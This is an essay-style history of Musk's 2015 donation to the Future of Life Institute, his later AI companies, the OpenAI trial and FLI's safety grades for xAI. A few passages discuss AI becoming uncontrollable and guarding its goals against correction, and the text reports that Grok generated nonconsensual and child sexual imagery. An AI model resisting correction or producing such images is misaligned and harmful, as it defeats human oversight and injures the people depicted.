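Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, tried to show that the two sides were not far apart. She recommended a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, who joked that skeptics and believers held the same position, that a few bright people should work on the problem and nobody should panic. Alexander had looked for eminent researchers who took the risk seriously, so his list cannot show how common their view was. His joke also leaves out a serious disagreement, because Musk thought AI was probably humanity's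 greatest danger, which calls for a much larger effort.

A related criticism is that stories about extinction make people forget the harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have since tested this and found that people remained alert to present dangers even after encountering apocalyptic warnings, as AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025) reported. That should reassure people who give such warnings, but it only partly answers Selman and Krakovna, who complained about what newspapers chose to print. If newspapers leave out present harms, readers may not learn of them.

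### Whether the gift made the subject respectable

The gift may have given AI risk research legitimacy by attracting attention, winning over other public figures, drawing in academics and encouraging other funders. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

Conn's review of 2015 lists six outlets that covered the gift, including Fast Company, TechCrunch, Wired and Mashable. But it lists about fifteen for the open letter, so the institute would have had plenty of publicity that month without Musk's money. The gift did change the story somewhat, because Musk had been warning about AI for months and Engadget now wrote that he was "actually doing something".

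Bill Gates is the main example of a public figure who came to support the work. On January 28, two weeks after the announcement, he wrote in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that he did not understand why some people were not concerned about superintelligence. It was his only mention of AI in the session, but Emerj considers it the tipping point for press interest in his views. On March 29 he discussed AI with Musk and Robin Li, the head of Baidu, at the Boao Forum in China. Musk compared AI to nuclear energy, which is easy to release and very difficult to contain. Gates said that he shared these concerns and asked of people who dismissed them, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" *Gates & Musk discuss AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that he also called the institute's research program "absolutely fantastic".

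This was valuable praise from a founder of Microsoft and famous philanthropist. The gift gave Gates a program to praise, but it probably was not the source of his opinion. CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015) reports that he also said he would "highly recommend" Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is a more likely source. Gates did not always sound so worried afterward. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk says A.I. is 'quite dangerous technology'*, contrasted Musk's view with a remark by Gates that "there's no threat".

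The evidence about academics is better. Nearly 300 teams applied, and the winners included Dietterich; Veloso, a past president of the AAAI; and Francesca Rossi, the president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. These leaders of the mainstream field let the institute quote them in its press release. Rossi said the program "fills a gap" in international funding. The simplest explanation for the number of applications is that researchers needed money and almost nobody else was funding this work. It is impossible to know whether Musk's name attracted more applicants than it put off, since there was no similar competition with a little-known donor to compare.

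Dietterich co-wrote the January article that some readers took as dismissing the danger of AI, and in July he accepted a grant funded largely by Musk, the man most associated with warnings about that danger. The two actions were consistent, because he believed that people could give machines disastrous instructions, and the program funded work on machines that cope safely with what their designers failed to foresee.

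Among other funders, Open Philanthropy clearly joined because of the program, since it added money to the same round of grants. The other examples are weaker. Russell and Tegmark mentioned a "subsequent" $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation, but that shows only that the money came later. They also cited the billion dollars promised to the new AI lab OpenAI, but Musk was one of its main backers, so this is better evidence of his own continuing interest than of his influence on other donors.

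### Musk's authority and the researchers'

The institute and Musk supported each other in a somewhat circular way. In January Musk said he was giving because leading AI researchers considered safety important. In July the institute repeated that the researchers' agreement had moved him to pay for the program, although he had made his offer before the researchers met. It also used Musk's name to interest the press in the researchers. International Business Times then reprinted Musk's January remark about leading AI researchers' views but didn't quote any AI researchers.

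Musk and the researchers each had something the other lacked: he had an audience of millions, and they understood AI. Neither his fame nor the value of their endorsement depended on the other side, so their support for each other was not merely circular.

More seriously, Musk and the letter's signers were endorsing different things. The signers wanted research on making AI robust and beneficial, while Musk feared that civilization might not recover. Short news stories easily merged the two, making it seem that the researchers shared his fear. Before anyone outside the institute's circle knew about the gift, Popular Science had pointed out that the BBC and CNET were doing much the same with the letter. This made the subject look more urgent to the public, but also more foolish to researchers who thought superintelligence was decades or centuries away.

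### What studies of the coverage found

Some researchers have tried to measure how the public image of AI changed. Their results help separate Musk's influence from other causes, although none isolates the effect of the gift.

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than 3 million New York Times articles published from January 1986 to May 2016 and extracted about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned artificial intelligence or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated its relevance and optimism, and marked any hopes or fears, such as the fear of losing control of AI. An article counted as expressing a fear if at least one worker marked that fear in at least one of its paragraphs.

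That is a loose standard. Fast and Horvitz tested it on paragraphs about military uses of AI and found that about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected were not about that subject. Requiring two workers to agree removed the errors but missed 41 percent of the genuine cases. They preferred to tolerate some errors because they found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years.

In the newspaper Fast and Horvitz studied, the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. They found a similar recent rise on Reddit, so the trend was probably not limited to that newspaper. They quote a 2015 article about the worries of "Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking", which suggests that the two men contributed to the trend.

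Coverage of AI in general began to rise steeply in late 2009, five years before the gift. Fast and Horvitz did not know the cause, but they noted that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar. An article from that year described computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz and Selman had chaired the panel behind the meeting. Researchers could therefore get this worry into the newspapers without a celebrity, although they drew far less attention than Musk later did.

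Optimistic articles in the study also outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, and both kinds increased after 2009. This gives little support to the idea that alarm took over the coverage. Horvitz was not a detached observer, since he had helped to organize the San Juan conference, but the method was open and others did the ratings.

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, looked at Twitter from 2007 to 2018. They found that people mostly associated the risk of AI with existential risk, and that this image became popular "after the fourth quarter of 2014". They attributed the change to public statements by experts, since no AI disaster had occurred. The date is imprecise. If the change began during that quarter, Musk's demon speech is an obvious candidate and the gift came too late to start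 it. The letter and the gift, which came only four days apart, could both have played a part if the change began in January 2015.

In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), the sociologist Vassilis Galanos compiled a chronology of press warnings about AI made between 2014 and 2018 by prestigious people whose expertise lay in other fields, and traced their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. He found that people with expertise in AI were largely absent from these debates. His doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), names Musk and Hawking among the public figures who made such statements.

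Galanos's description fits much of the press coverage of the gift, which quoted Musk far more readily than any computer scientist, but it fits the institute's own work less well. AI researchers helped to write the priorities document and won most of the grants, though few newspaper readers heard about it. The thesis also complicates the critics' picture of sober scientists and celebrities who hype their work. The 25 AI specialists Galanos interviewed in Britain worried that hype would lead people to expect or fear more than the field could deliver, but many admitted that they often had to exaggerate a little themselves to win funding.

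Musk was still prominent in coverage of AI three years after the gift. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen and Nielsen, covers eight months of reporting in six British news outlets. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*, 12 percent of the articles mentioned him. That is a large share for one person, but he also ran a carmaker that used AI and had helped found OpenAI, so many of those articles may have had nothing to do with his warnings or his donation.

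Companies had far more influence on the coverage than people warning of catastrophe did. Bengio and Atkinson had feared in 2015 that the alarm would turn people against AI, but by 2018 nearly 60 percent of British newspaper articles on AI were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. Industry also supplied a third of the sources, almost twice as many as universities. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* later described the general tone of AI coverage as positive, "even uncritical".

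## Musk's later work with the institute and his own AI companies

After January 2015 Musk continued to advise the institute, attend its conferences and sign its letters, but most of the money he spent on AI went elsewhere. Later in 2015 he helped found OpenAI, a laboratory that would build advanced AI, and in 2023 he founded a second AI company, xAI. By July 2026 the institute was publishing failing grades for xAI's safety practices.

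### Adviser and signatory

Musk agreed to join the institute's scientific advisory board in late summer 2014, months before he offered any definite sum, so the seat was not a reward for the money. The Register and Gizmodo both listed him as a member the following January.

It is harder to say when he left. An archived copy of the institute's Wikipedia article from March 2022 still lists him among the board's 14 members, but such articles are often out of date. The institute's biography page for Musk, still online in March 2026, describes him as the founder of SpaceX and "Tesla Motors", a name the carmaker dropped years ago, and mentions neither a role at the institute nor any dates. He probably served for at least seven years and may have left without an announcement. It is also unclear how much advice he gave. He went through the grant plans in San Juan, but the board also included the actors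 Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman, so the institute presumably valued some members mainly for their fame.

In July 2015 Musk signed a second letter from the institute, which called for a ban on autonomous weapons (Huddleston, 2015). It was more political than the January letter, whose signers had asked only for research, and closer to the regulation Musk had favored in 2014. That summer he sat on a panel about AI at Effective Altruism Global, a conference series for the effective altruism movement. The institute also took part in the series. Tallinn spoke at the Oxford conference at the end of August (Future of Life Institute, 2015).

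Musk was also among the roughly 100 people who attended the institute's second large AI conference, held in January 2017 at the Asilomar conference grounds in California. The participants drew up 23 principles for developing AI, which 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people eventually signed. Musk signed, as did his future competitors Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who had called Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons exaggerated, also attended and signed.

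In July 2018 Musk joined DeepMind's three founders in signing the institute's pledge, which called for laws against lethal autonomous weapons. He had left OpenAI's board five months earlier.

### OpenAI and the money Musk gave it

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever among its founders. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported that at least three figures for Musk's support have circulated. At the launch, OpenAI said he had committed to eventually donating as much as $1 billion. In 2023 he wrote on X that he had given $100 million. In April 2026 he testified, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." He had made quarterly donations and paid the rent on an office building.

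The sworn figure is the most credible of the three, because it was the least flattering and OpenAI's lawyer could have challenged it. It is less than 4 percent of the announced maximum but almost four times the gift to the Future of Life Institute. By contrast, the Musk Foundation apparently paid the whole $10 million promised to the institute.

The two donations also funded different work. The institute's grantees, mostly at universities, studied how to make AI robust and beneficial, while OpenAI's staff were to build the technology. Musk told the jury that he had wanted a nonprofit because he was concerned about safety and did not want companies like Google to be the only ones in control of AI's future. He has also traced OpenAI to his quarrel with Larry Page. Grants for safety research could not change who owned the best AI, so a donor worried about who controlled it had a reason to go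 further than Musk had in January.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders needed much more money and were discussing a for-profit subsidiary. According to Bloomberg, one plan would have given Musk a majority interest and almost complete control at first. He could have appointed four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have appointed one each. Musk testified that new investors would soon have diluted his share, and that the others' objections to the plan were the "final straw" for him.

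In Altman's account of the negotiations, reported in KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse, Musk first suggested that he himself should have 90 percent of the equity. When the others asked what would happen if he died, Musk said control might pass to his children. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* adds that Musk had also pushed for a merger with Tesla. As a defendant, Altman had a motive to make Musk look greedy, but Musk did not deny that the plan would have given him a majority.

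Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI said that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and that his departure would "eliminate a potential future conflict", according to Fortune (2018). OpenAI also said he would stay on as an adviser and keep donating. Its lawyers later said his contributions ended in September 2020.

Josh Achiam, a researcher who was OpenAI's chief futurist by the time of the trial, described the staff meeting at which Musk explained his departure. As Achiam remembered it, Musk planned to pursue AGI elsewhere and wanted to build it very fast because he worried that somebody else would do the wrong thing with it. Achiam told him in front of everyone that racing was reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. At the next meeting, Achiam's colleagues gave him a golden jackass trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety." The trophy came from Amodei, who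 had helped choose the winners of the institute's grant competition three years before.

Achiam testified for OpenAI's side, owned a stake in the company worth more than $50 million, and was recalling a conversation from eight years earlier. Still, it would have been foolish to invent a public argument and a trophy when so many colleagues had been present. If the account is accurate, Musk's approach had changed greatly since December 2014, when his fear of reckless developers nearly kept him from giving, and in 2018 a safety-minded employee thought Musk himself was being reckless.

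### The pause letter

In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. Musk signed it, and his name came first in the headline of Kahn (2023), *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. He had little to do with the text. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign.

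The request for a six-month pause applied only to the few companies able to train a model larger than GPT-4, so it was narrower than many headlines suggested. It did not affect products already on sale or most AI research. The institute hoped the companies would use the time to agree on safer ways of working. It believed that they would like to pause but felt too much pressure from one another, and that a public commitment by all of them would help.

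Musk predicted that leading developers would "not heed this warning, but at least it was said," and they did not pause.

Musk founded xAI the same year, which raises the suspicion that he signed the letter for business reasons. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have held up OpenAI and Google while leaving a newcomer free to hire people, buy chips and train its first models. The institute answered a similar worry about other countries by saying that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. Musk also predicted that nobody would observe the pause, which makes a business motive less likely because an ignored pause gives a rival no advantage. He had been warning about AI for so long that it would be surprising if he had signed purely for business reasons, but he can't have thought that the danger required him to stay out of the field.

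The institute's two later statements went much further. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, described the statement's signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included Bengio and Wozniak, who had signed the pause letter with Musk, as well as Frank Wilczek, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

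Musk is not among the prominent signatories. He almost certainly did not sign, since the institute would hardly have left him out of such a varied and famous group of supporters.

In March 2026 the institute organized the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which also calls for a ban on superintelligence until it is proven safe, and for criminal liability for executives whose AI systems cause catastrophes. More than a million people had signed it by September. Musk is not among the endorsers whose names were widely reported, but the number of signatures makes it less certain that he did not sign. Either measure would have applied to his own business, whereas the pause proposed in the earlier letter would not have affected his company because it did not yet have a model.

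### His reasons for building AI himself

Musk has given different reasons for building AI, though each concerns what other people would do with it. In 2015 he wanted a counterweight to Google. In 2018, if Achiam remembers correctly, he wanted to reach AGI before somebody with worse intentions did. At the trial, according to Axios, he argued that the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", which would be a reason to run a nonprofit.

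xAI was a for-profit company from the start. SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, and by July the AI Safety Newsletter, in Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #77*, was calling the business SpaceXAI.

In August 2026, Musk held his first meeting with the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. According to a report by The Information, relayed by Landymore (2026) in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Musk told them that AI models would inevitably become too advanced for humans to control, and that SpaceX's AI division therefore had to build the technology before other companies did.

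Landymore thought this made "zero sense", because if nobody will be able to control the machine, it should not matter who builds it. He compared Musk to someone who believes that nuclear war will kill everyone and wants to own the biggest bomb first. He also noted that Musk, unlike rivals such as Anthropic, had not claimed that his company could be trusted to build AI safely.

The argument can be read as coherent, because a machine that nobody can control may still act on whatever goals its makers gave it. On Bostrom's account, the machine would have reasons to protect those goals from later changes. The builder would then have one chance to get them right, so it would matter a great deal who the builder was. Parents similarly have some influence over children whom they will not be able to control as adults. Musk did not say this in the remarks that Landymore relayed, so this reading may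 be too generous to him.

The repaired argument also requires that Musk's company know how to give a machine good goals, or at least be more likely than its competitors to succeed. Russell, Evans and the MIRI researchers worked on this problem with Musk's money in 2015. Being first doesn't solve it, and rushing to be first leaves less time to work on it.

Whether Musk's later conduct contradicts the gift depends on which part of it one considers. Paying for safety research is compatible with building AI, and a donor who thinks advanced AI is coming in any case could reasonably do both. DeepMind's founders sat on the scientific committee of the San Juan conference while running an AI company, and many of the people who take the danger most seriously have since gone to work for AI companies.

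What Musk told Cursor's staff conflicts more sharply with the purpose of the gift. The program he announced in January 2015, in the statement that Robohub relayed, included research on keeping AI under human control. Paying for that research makes sense only if control might be possible. If Musk meant what he told the staff, he no longer believed it would be, at least in the long run. He may have changed his mind, since AI had become much more capable in eleven years. He may also have been exaggerating to motivate a room full of new employees.

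In an October 2014 speech, Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon and mocked the summoner's confidence that he could control it. That speech is the more awkward one to compare with his position in 2026, which was that nobody could control AI and that he should be the one to build it.

### The 2026 trial

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched themselves by turning it into a business with Microsoft's backing. The case reached a jury in Oakland in April 2026. Musk wanted both men removed from their posts, the for-profit conversion reversed, and damages that news reports put at figures from $134 billion to more than $150 billion. His lawyers said he meant to donate any damages to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. According to KTVU, the judge would not let them tell the jury that Musk was not asking for money.

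Musk presented himself as a long-standing advocate of AI safety. Questioned by his own lawyer, he said that he had talked about the subject to "anyone and everyone", so often that his brother called it a buzzkill, and that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about it. He argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it.

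Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, mocked the idea of Musk as "the paladin of safety and regulation". He asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that the Obama meeting was about AI safety.

Musk's claim does not depend on that meeting. His 2014 warnings are on video and in print, and the Future of Life Institute was paying researchers with his money before OpenAI existed. The gift is probably his best evidence, because it cost him money and gave him no control over the results. However, it supports a claim about 2015, and Savitt's cross-examination was mostly about later years.

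On April 29, Savitt asked Musk whether it was a safety risk for an AI company to operate for profit, and Musk said that it "creates some safety risk." Savitt then asked whether xAI suffered from that risk, and Musk said "Yes."

Musk then said he had nothing against for-profit AI companies, but objected to people who start a nonprofit and turn it into a for-profit company, which he called "having your cake and eating it too." That is a fair point about donors, who may feel cheated when a charity they supported makes somebody rich. But it doesn't address safety, because if the pursuit of profit makes AI more dangerous, it does so whether or not the company began as a charity. Sarah Eddy, another of OpenAI's lawyers, used this in her closing argument, telling the jury that if Musk had really believed AGI must come from an open-source nonprofit, he would have set up his own company as one.

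Axios reported that Musk could avoid elaborating on xAI because SpaceX was in the quiet period that securities regulators require before a public offering. He was also vague about what OpenAI did for safety, but maintained that a company seeking profit could not be safe. Savitt asked him about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities and safety tests. Musk answered, "Why would it be a card?" xAI publishes the same kind of document under the name "model card".

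Part of the trial concerned what conditions Musk had placed on his donations to OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers argued that there were none, and his former chief of staff, Sam Teller, testified that he had not heard of any. The terms of the 2015 gift to the institute were much clearer, because it went to a program with a published purpose, rules for applicants and a limit of $2 million a year. If the institute had spent that money on starting a company, Musk could have cited the request for proposals, whereas in the OpenAI case he had to persuade a jury of what everyone involved had understood a decade earlier.

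The jury never reached that question. On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims, including those against Microsoft. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit. The judge said a substantial amount of evidence supported their finding.

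Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit and said the precedent would be "incredibly destructive to charitable giving in America" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). He was right that nobody had ruled on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity. OpenAI's victory is also not evidence against Musk's own safety record, since nobody had ruled on that.

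### The institute's grades for xAI

Twice a year, the institute publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade the leading AI companies. The United Nations University reported that xAI received a D- in the first index, published in December 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) raised the grade to a D and ranked xAI fourth of eight companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it a failing grade and ranked it seventh of nine.

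| Domain | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (score out of 4.3) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | D | D- |
| Current harms | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
| Information sharing | C | D |

xAI's grade fell in four of the six domains and was already the lowest possible in the other two. Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. Musk's company scored higher than the other two but had the lowest score of the American companies.

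The reviewers reported no progress at xAI. They wrote that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" and no sign that the company was engaging with existential safety. xAI had published a safety framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it had no procedure linking a breach of those thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. The company's tests for dangerous capabilities did not cover AI research and development, the capability most relevant to the long-standing concern about AI that improves itself.

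These findings weaken Musk's case for building advanced AI before others do. Who builds an uncontrollable AI matters only if the builder might give it better goals than others would, and a company without a real safety team is poorly placed to do that. The institute's summary of the 2026 results lists xAI with Google DeepMind and OpenAI as companies whose commercial conduct does not match their leaders' reassuring public statements.

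The grades reflect the opinions of seven experts, who weighted 37 indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. The evidence came from public material and a questionnaire, so a secretive company may look worse than it is. The December edition had 35 indicators, and the two new ones are both in current harms, so the two editions' totals are not strictly comparable. That change cannot explain the lower grades in the other domains. Six of the nine companies, including xAI, got an F for existential safety.

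xAI's F for current harms was rarer, shared only by Mistral. The grade may well be due to the behavior of xAI's chatbot, Grok. Axios noted during the trial that Grok had posted racist messages, created sexual images of adults without their consent and generated explicit images of children.

The institute also has an interest in the outcome, because it campaigns for a prohibition on what these companies are trying to build. It leaves the grading to the panel, though, and most of the members are academics. One member, Stuart Russell, led the largest research project of 2015 with money that came mostly from Musk. His grade for Musk's company is confidential, but he said of the industry that "the capabilities race has become more extreme."

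The Future of Life Institute also reported that xAI, like most of its Western competitors, was seeking defense partnerships. This does not by itself breach the 2018 pledge, which concerned lethal autonomous weapons, because military work also includes tasks such as logistics and translation.

xAI could not now make the sort of gift that Musk made in 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* page states that the institute does not accept donations from AI companies.

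### What the Musk Foundation paid for in 2025

Musk's private foundation still counts the development of safe AI among its purposes. It gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, and Tronco (2026), in *Elon Musk's $16 billion foundation gave away $400 million in 2025*, described the largest gifts from its tax return:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation, a nonprofit that Musk set up | More than $310 million | A school in Bastrop, Texas, and later perhaps a university |
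| A donor-advised fund at Fidelity Charitable | $20 million | Future grants, on which Musk can advise |
| Regional One Health Foundation, Memphis | $9.4 million | Patient care |
| Slingshot Memphis | $5.9 million | Evaluating programs against poverty |

None of these four recipients does AI risk research. Two are in the Memphis area, where xAI runs its main data centers. The four received about $345 million in total, leaving roughly $50 million in other grants, which could include a small gift to the field. Musk might also recommend a gift from the fund at Fidelity Charitable, which can hold money for years before passing it on. But the foundation made no gift to AI risk research large enough to appear in Tronco's account. Another $10 million gift would have been about a fortieth of the foundation's giving that year.

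The foundation has no employees, and Musk reported working for it about an hour a week. It held about $16 billion at the end of the year, so lack of money was not the obstacle. According to Isaacson's biography, Musk has little interest in ordinary philanthropy. He believes he can do more for humanity by leaving his wealth in his companies, and he considers AI safety one of their aims.

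## Disputes over the institute's independence from Musk

Musk's last known gift to the Future of Life Institute was $4 million in 2021, but people kept linking the institute to him for years. In 2023 reporters presented it as Musk-funded when it offered money to a far-right foundation in Sweden, and again when it published the pause letter. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed it in a campaign to find out which of the company's critics had ties to Musk. The institute's accounts show that little of its money came from him by then, although this does not settle every question about his influence.

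### The offer to a Swedish foundation

On January 13, 2023, the Swedish anti-racist magazine Expo reported that the institute had promised $100,000 to a foundation run by the senior editors of Nya Dagbladet, an online newspaper. In its headline, Expo called the institute an "Elon Musk-funded nonprofit" and the recipients a "pro-nazi group".

Expo had good grounds for its view of the newspaper. Nya Dagbladet promoted "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live in separate territories. Its editor-in-chief, Markus Andersson, had used an editorial on Holocaust Remembrance Day to dispute the number of Jews murdered. Before the 2022 Swedish election, another editor urged readers to vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent neo-Nazi group.

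The promise became known through public records. When Andersson applied to register the foundation, a county official doubted that its starting capital of about $9,500 was enough. Andersson answered that an American foundation had approved $100,000, and he submitted a letter signed by Tegmark. The institute would pay once the Swedish foundation was registered, which happened on October 20, 2022.

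Tegmark's first reply to Expo, in mid-December, was a flat denial: "We have not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia." He stopped answering once the magazine had shown him the letter. (The institute later said that his mother had died on the day Expo first wrote.)

The Future of Life Institute gave a fuller explanation in its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023). It described a seven-step process in which it tells an applicant that it intends to give, investigates further, and only then sends a binding contract. The Swedish proposal received a letter of intent in August 2022 but failed the investigation in November, about a month before Expo's first questions, and the institute paid nothing. It admitted that its early vetting had been insufficient and said it had taken the newspaper for a right-of-center one critical of the establishment.

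The November date comes from the institute itself, but it is plausible. The Swedish foundation had been registered for eight weeks when Expo got in touch, and it still had no money. Tegmark's denial is harder to defend because he had signed a letter confirming the grant. An applicant who received that letter would naturally think the institute had approved the money, whatever checks remained.

Musk seems to have had no part in this. Expo mentioned him only as an adviser and donor. The only connection it found between Tegmark and the newspaper was Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, who had written for the paper. The institute replied that the newspaper had never paid Shapiro and that the proposal included no money for him. Tegmark told VICE World News that Musk "plays no role in our grantmaking decisions" and that none of Musk's donations would have gone to the Swedish foundation.

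Nobody can really prove where a particular dollar in a shared account came from, but the amounts support Tegmark. The Future of Life Institute's accounts show that it began 2022 with net assets of $537 million, and Musk's 2021 gift was less than 1 percent of that. Expo's headline was true in that Musk had funded the institute, but it was misleading as a hint about who was behind the offer, and it distracted from better questions about the brother and the vetting.

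Expo and VICE World News still described Musk as an adviser in January 2023, more than eight years after he agreed to join the board.

### The EU register and the pause letter

Two months later the institute published the pause letter, which Musk signed. Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing risks to society* described the institute as "primarily funded by the Musk Foundation" and also named Founders Pledge, a London-based group, as a funder. The German broadcaster DW made the same claim about Musk, citing the EU Transparency Register, a public list in which organizations that lobby the European Union's institutions declare, among other things, who funds them.

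The entry almost certainly covered 2021 and referred to Musk's $4 million gift that year, worth roughly €3.5 million. It cannot have covered 2022, because the institute received only $21,898 from all its donors that year. Musk is not known to have given the institute anything between his $10 million gift in 2015 and the one in 2021.

The description was badly wrong even for 2021. That year Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, more than 160 times as much as Musk gave. The entry named Musk as the main funder, so it must have left this gift out. The institute may have treated the gift as an endowment, separate from the money it raised for its yearly budget, but the reason for the omission is unclear.

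The reporters had relied on an official register in which organizations supply the information for their own entries. The institute therefore bears some of the blame for the mistake, especially since it refers readers of its website to the entry for details of its funding.

Reuters later corrected a follow-up article, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, to call the Musk Foundation "a major, not the primary donor". The new wording was more accurate but still overstated the foundation's role, since its last known gift was two years old and came to less than 1 percent of what Buterin had given.

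In the same article, Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work was cited in the letter, said the letter promoted certain priorities and "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI" while ignoring harms that people were already suffering. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work was also cited, found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a warning about propaganda and untruth, given reports that misinformation had increased on Twitter since he bought it.

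Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, and called it "quite hilarious" that people saw it as Musk's attempt to slow the competition. Tegmark was answering the claim that Musk was behind the letter, but Mitchell had made a different complaint. An organization can set priorities that suit its supporters even if they write none of its letters, if only because people tend to support organizations whose priorities they already share.

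### OpenAI's subpoena

In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits for information. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* names the institute among them, along with the San Francisco Foundation and the AI policy group Encode.

In many of the subpoenas, OpenAI asked whether Musk had funded the nonprofit or was involved with it. According to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*, those that reporters reviewed also demanded donor information and all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In Encode's subpoena, OpenAI also requested documents about any involvement Musk had in founding the group.

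OpenAI suspected an organized campaign, and Jason Kwon, one of its executives, said it was examining whether newly active critics had coordinated with Musk and who had paid for their campaigns. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, an article about Encode and similar groups, quotes Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, complaining that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". On its website, OpenAI cites press reports of a smear campaign led by Musk and his intermediaries, and says there is evidence that he coordinated with Zuckerberg, which explains why the subpoenas mentioned Meta.

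The nonprofits saw the demands as intimidation. Some reported that insurers had refused to cover them. Several OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic. In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared OpenAI's theory to the "vast right wing conspiracy" that people had invoked in the 1990s to dismiss true allegations against Bill Clinton.

OpenAI had better grounds for asking the institute about Musk than for asking most of the others. Three of the others, the San Francisco Foundation, Encode and the Midas Project, denied taking his money, while the institute credits him on its website with funding its first grant program. In other respects, the institute fit Kwon's theory poorly. It had published its first open letter on AI eleven months before OpenAI opened, so it was not a newly active critic. It also had no part in Musk's lawsuit. Of the seven nonprofits, only Encode had filed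 a brief supporting some of his arguments.

Kindora, a website that compiles nonprofits' tax returns, lists a $2,470,096 grant from the institute to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for several projects, including Encode. This might have interested OpenAI, because a donor to the institute could indirectly have helped pay for Encode's work. But the institute probably made the grant after 2021, in which case nearly all the money came from Buterin.

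The subpoenas led to no finding about the institute at the trial, where the jury ruled only on the time limit and not on who funded OpenAI's critics. On its finances page, the Future of Life Institute says that Jaan Tallinn, a past donor, takes part in decisions as one of its five directors, and adds, "No other donor past or present influences FLI's positions." Any organization in its place would presumably say the same, so the financial figures are more useful evidence.

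### What Musk gave

There are two known donations to the institute from Musk or his foundation:

| Year | Amount | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $10 million | The grant competitions of 2015 and 2018, with about $2.5 million not matched to any grant |
| 2021 | $4 million | None known |

VICE World News listed the same two gifts in 2023. The second was about 2.5 percent of the Musk Foundation's giving to nonprofits in 2021, which totaled about $160 million according to The Star's *Elon Musk’s US$5.7bil mystery gift went to his own charity* (2022). The foundation held $9.4 billion at the end of that year.

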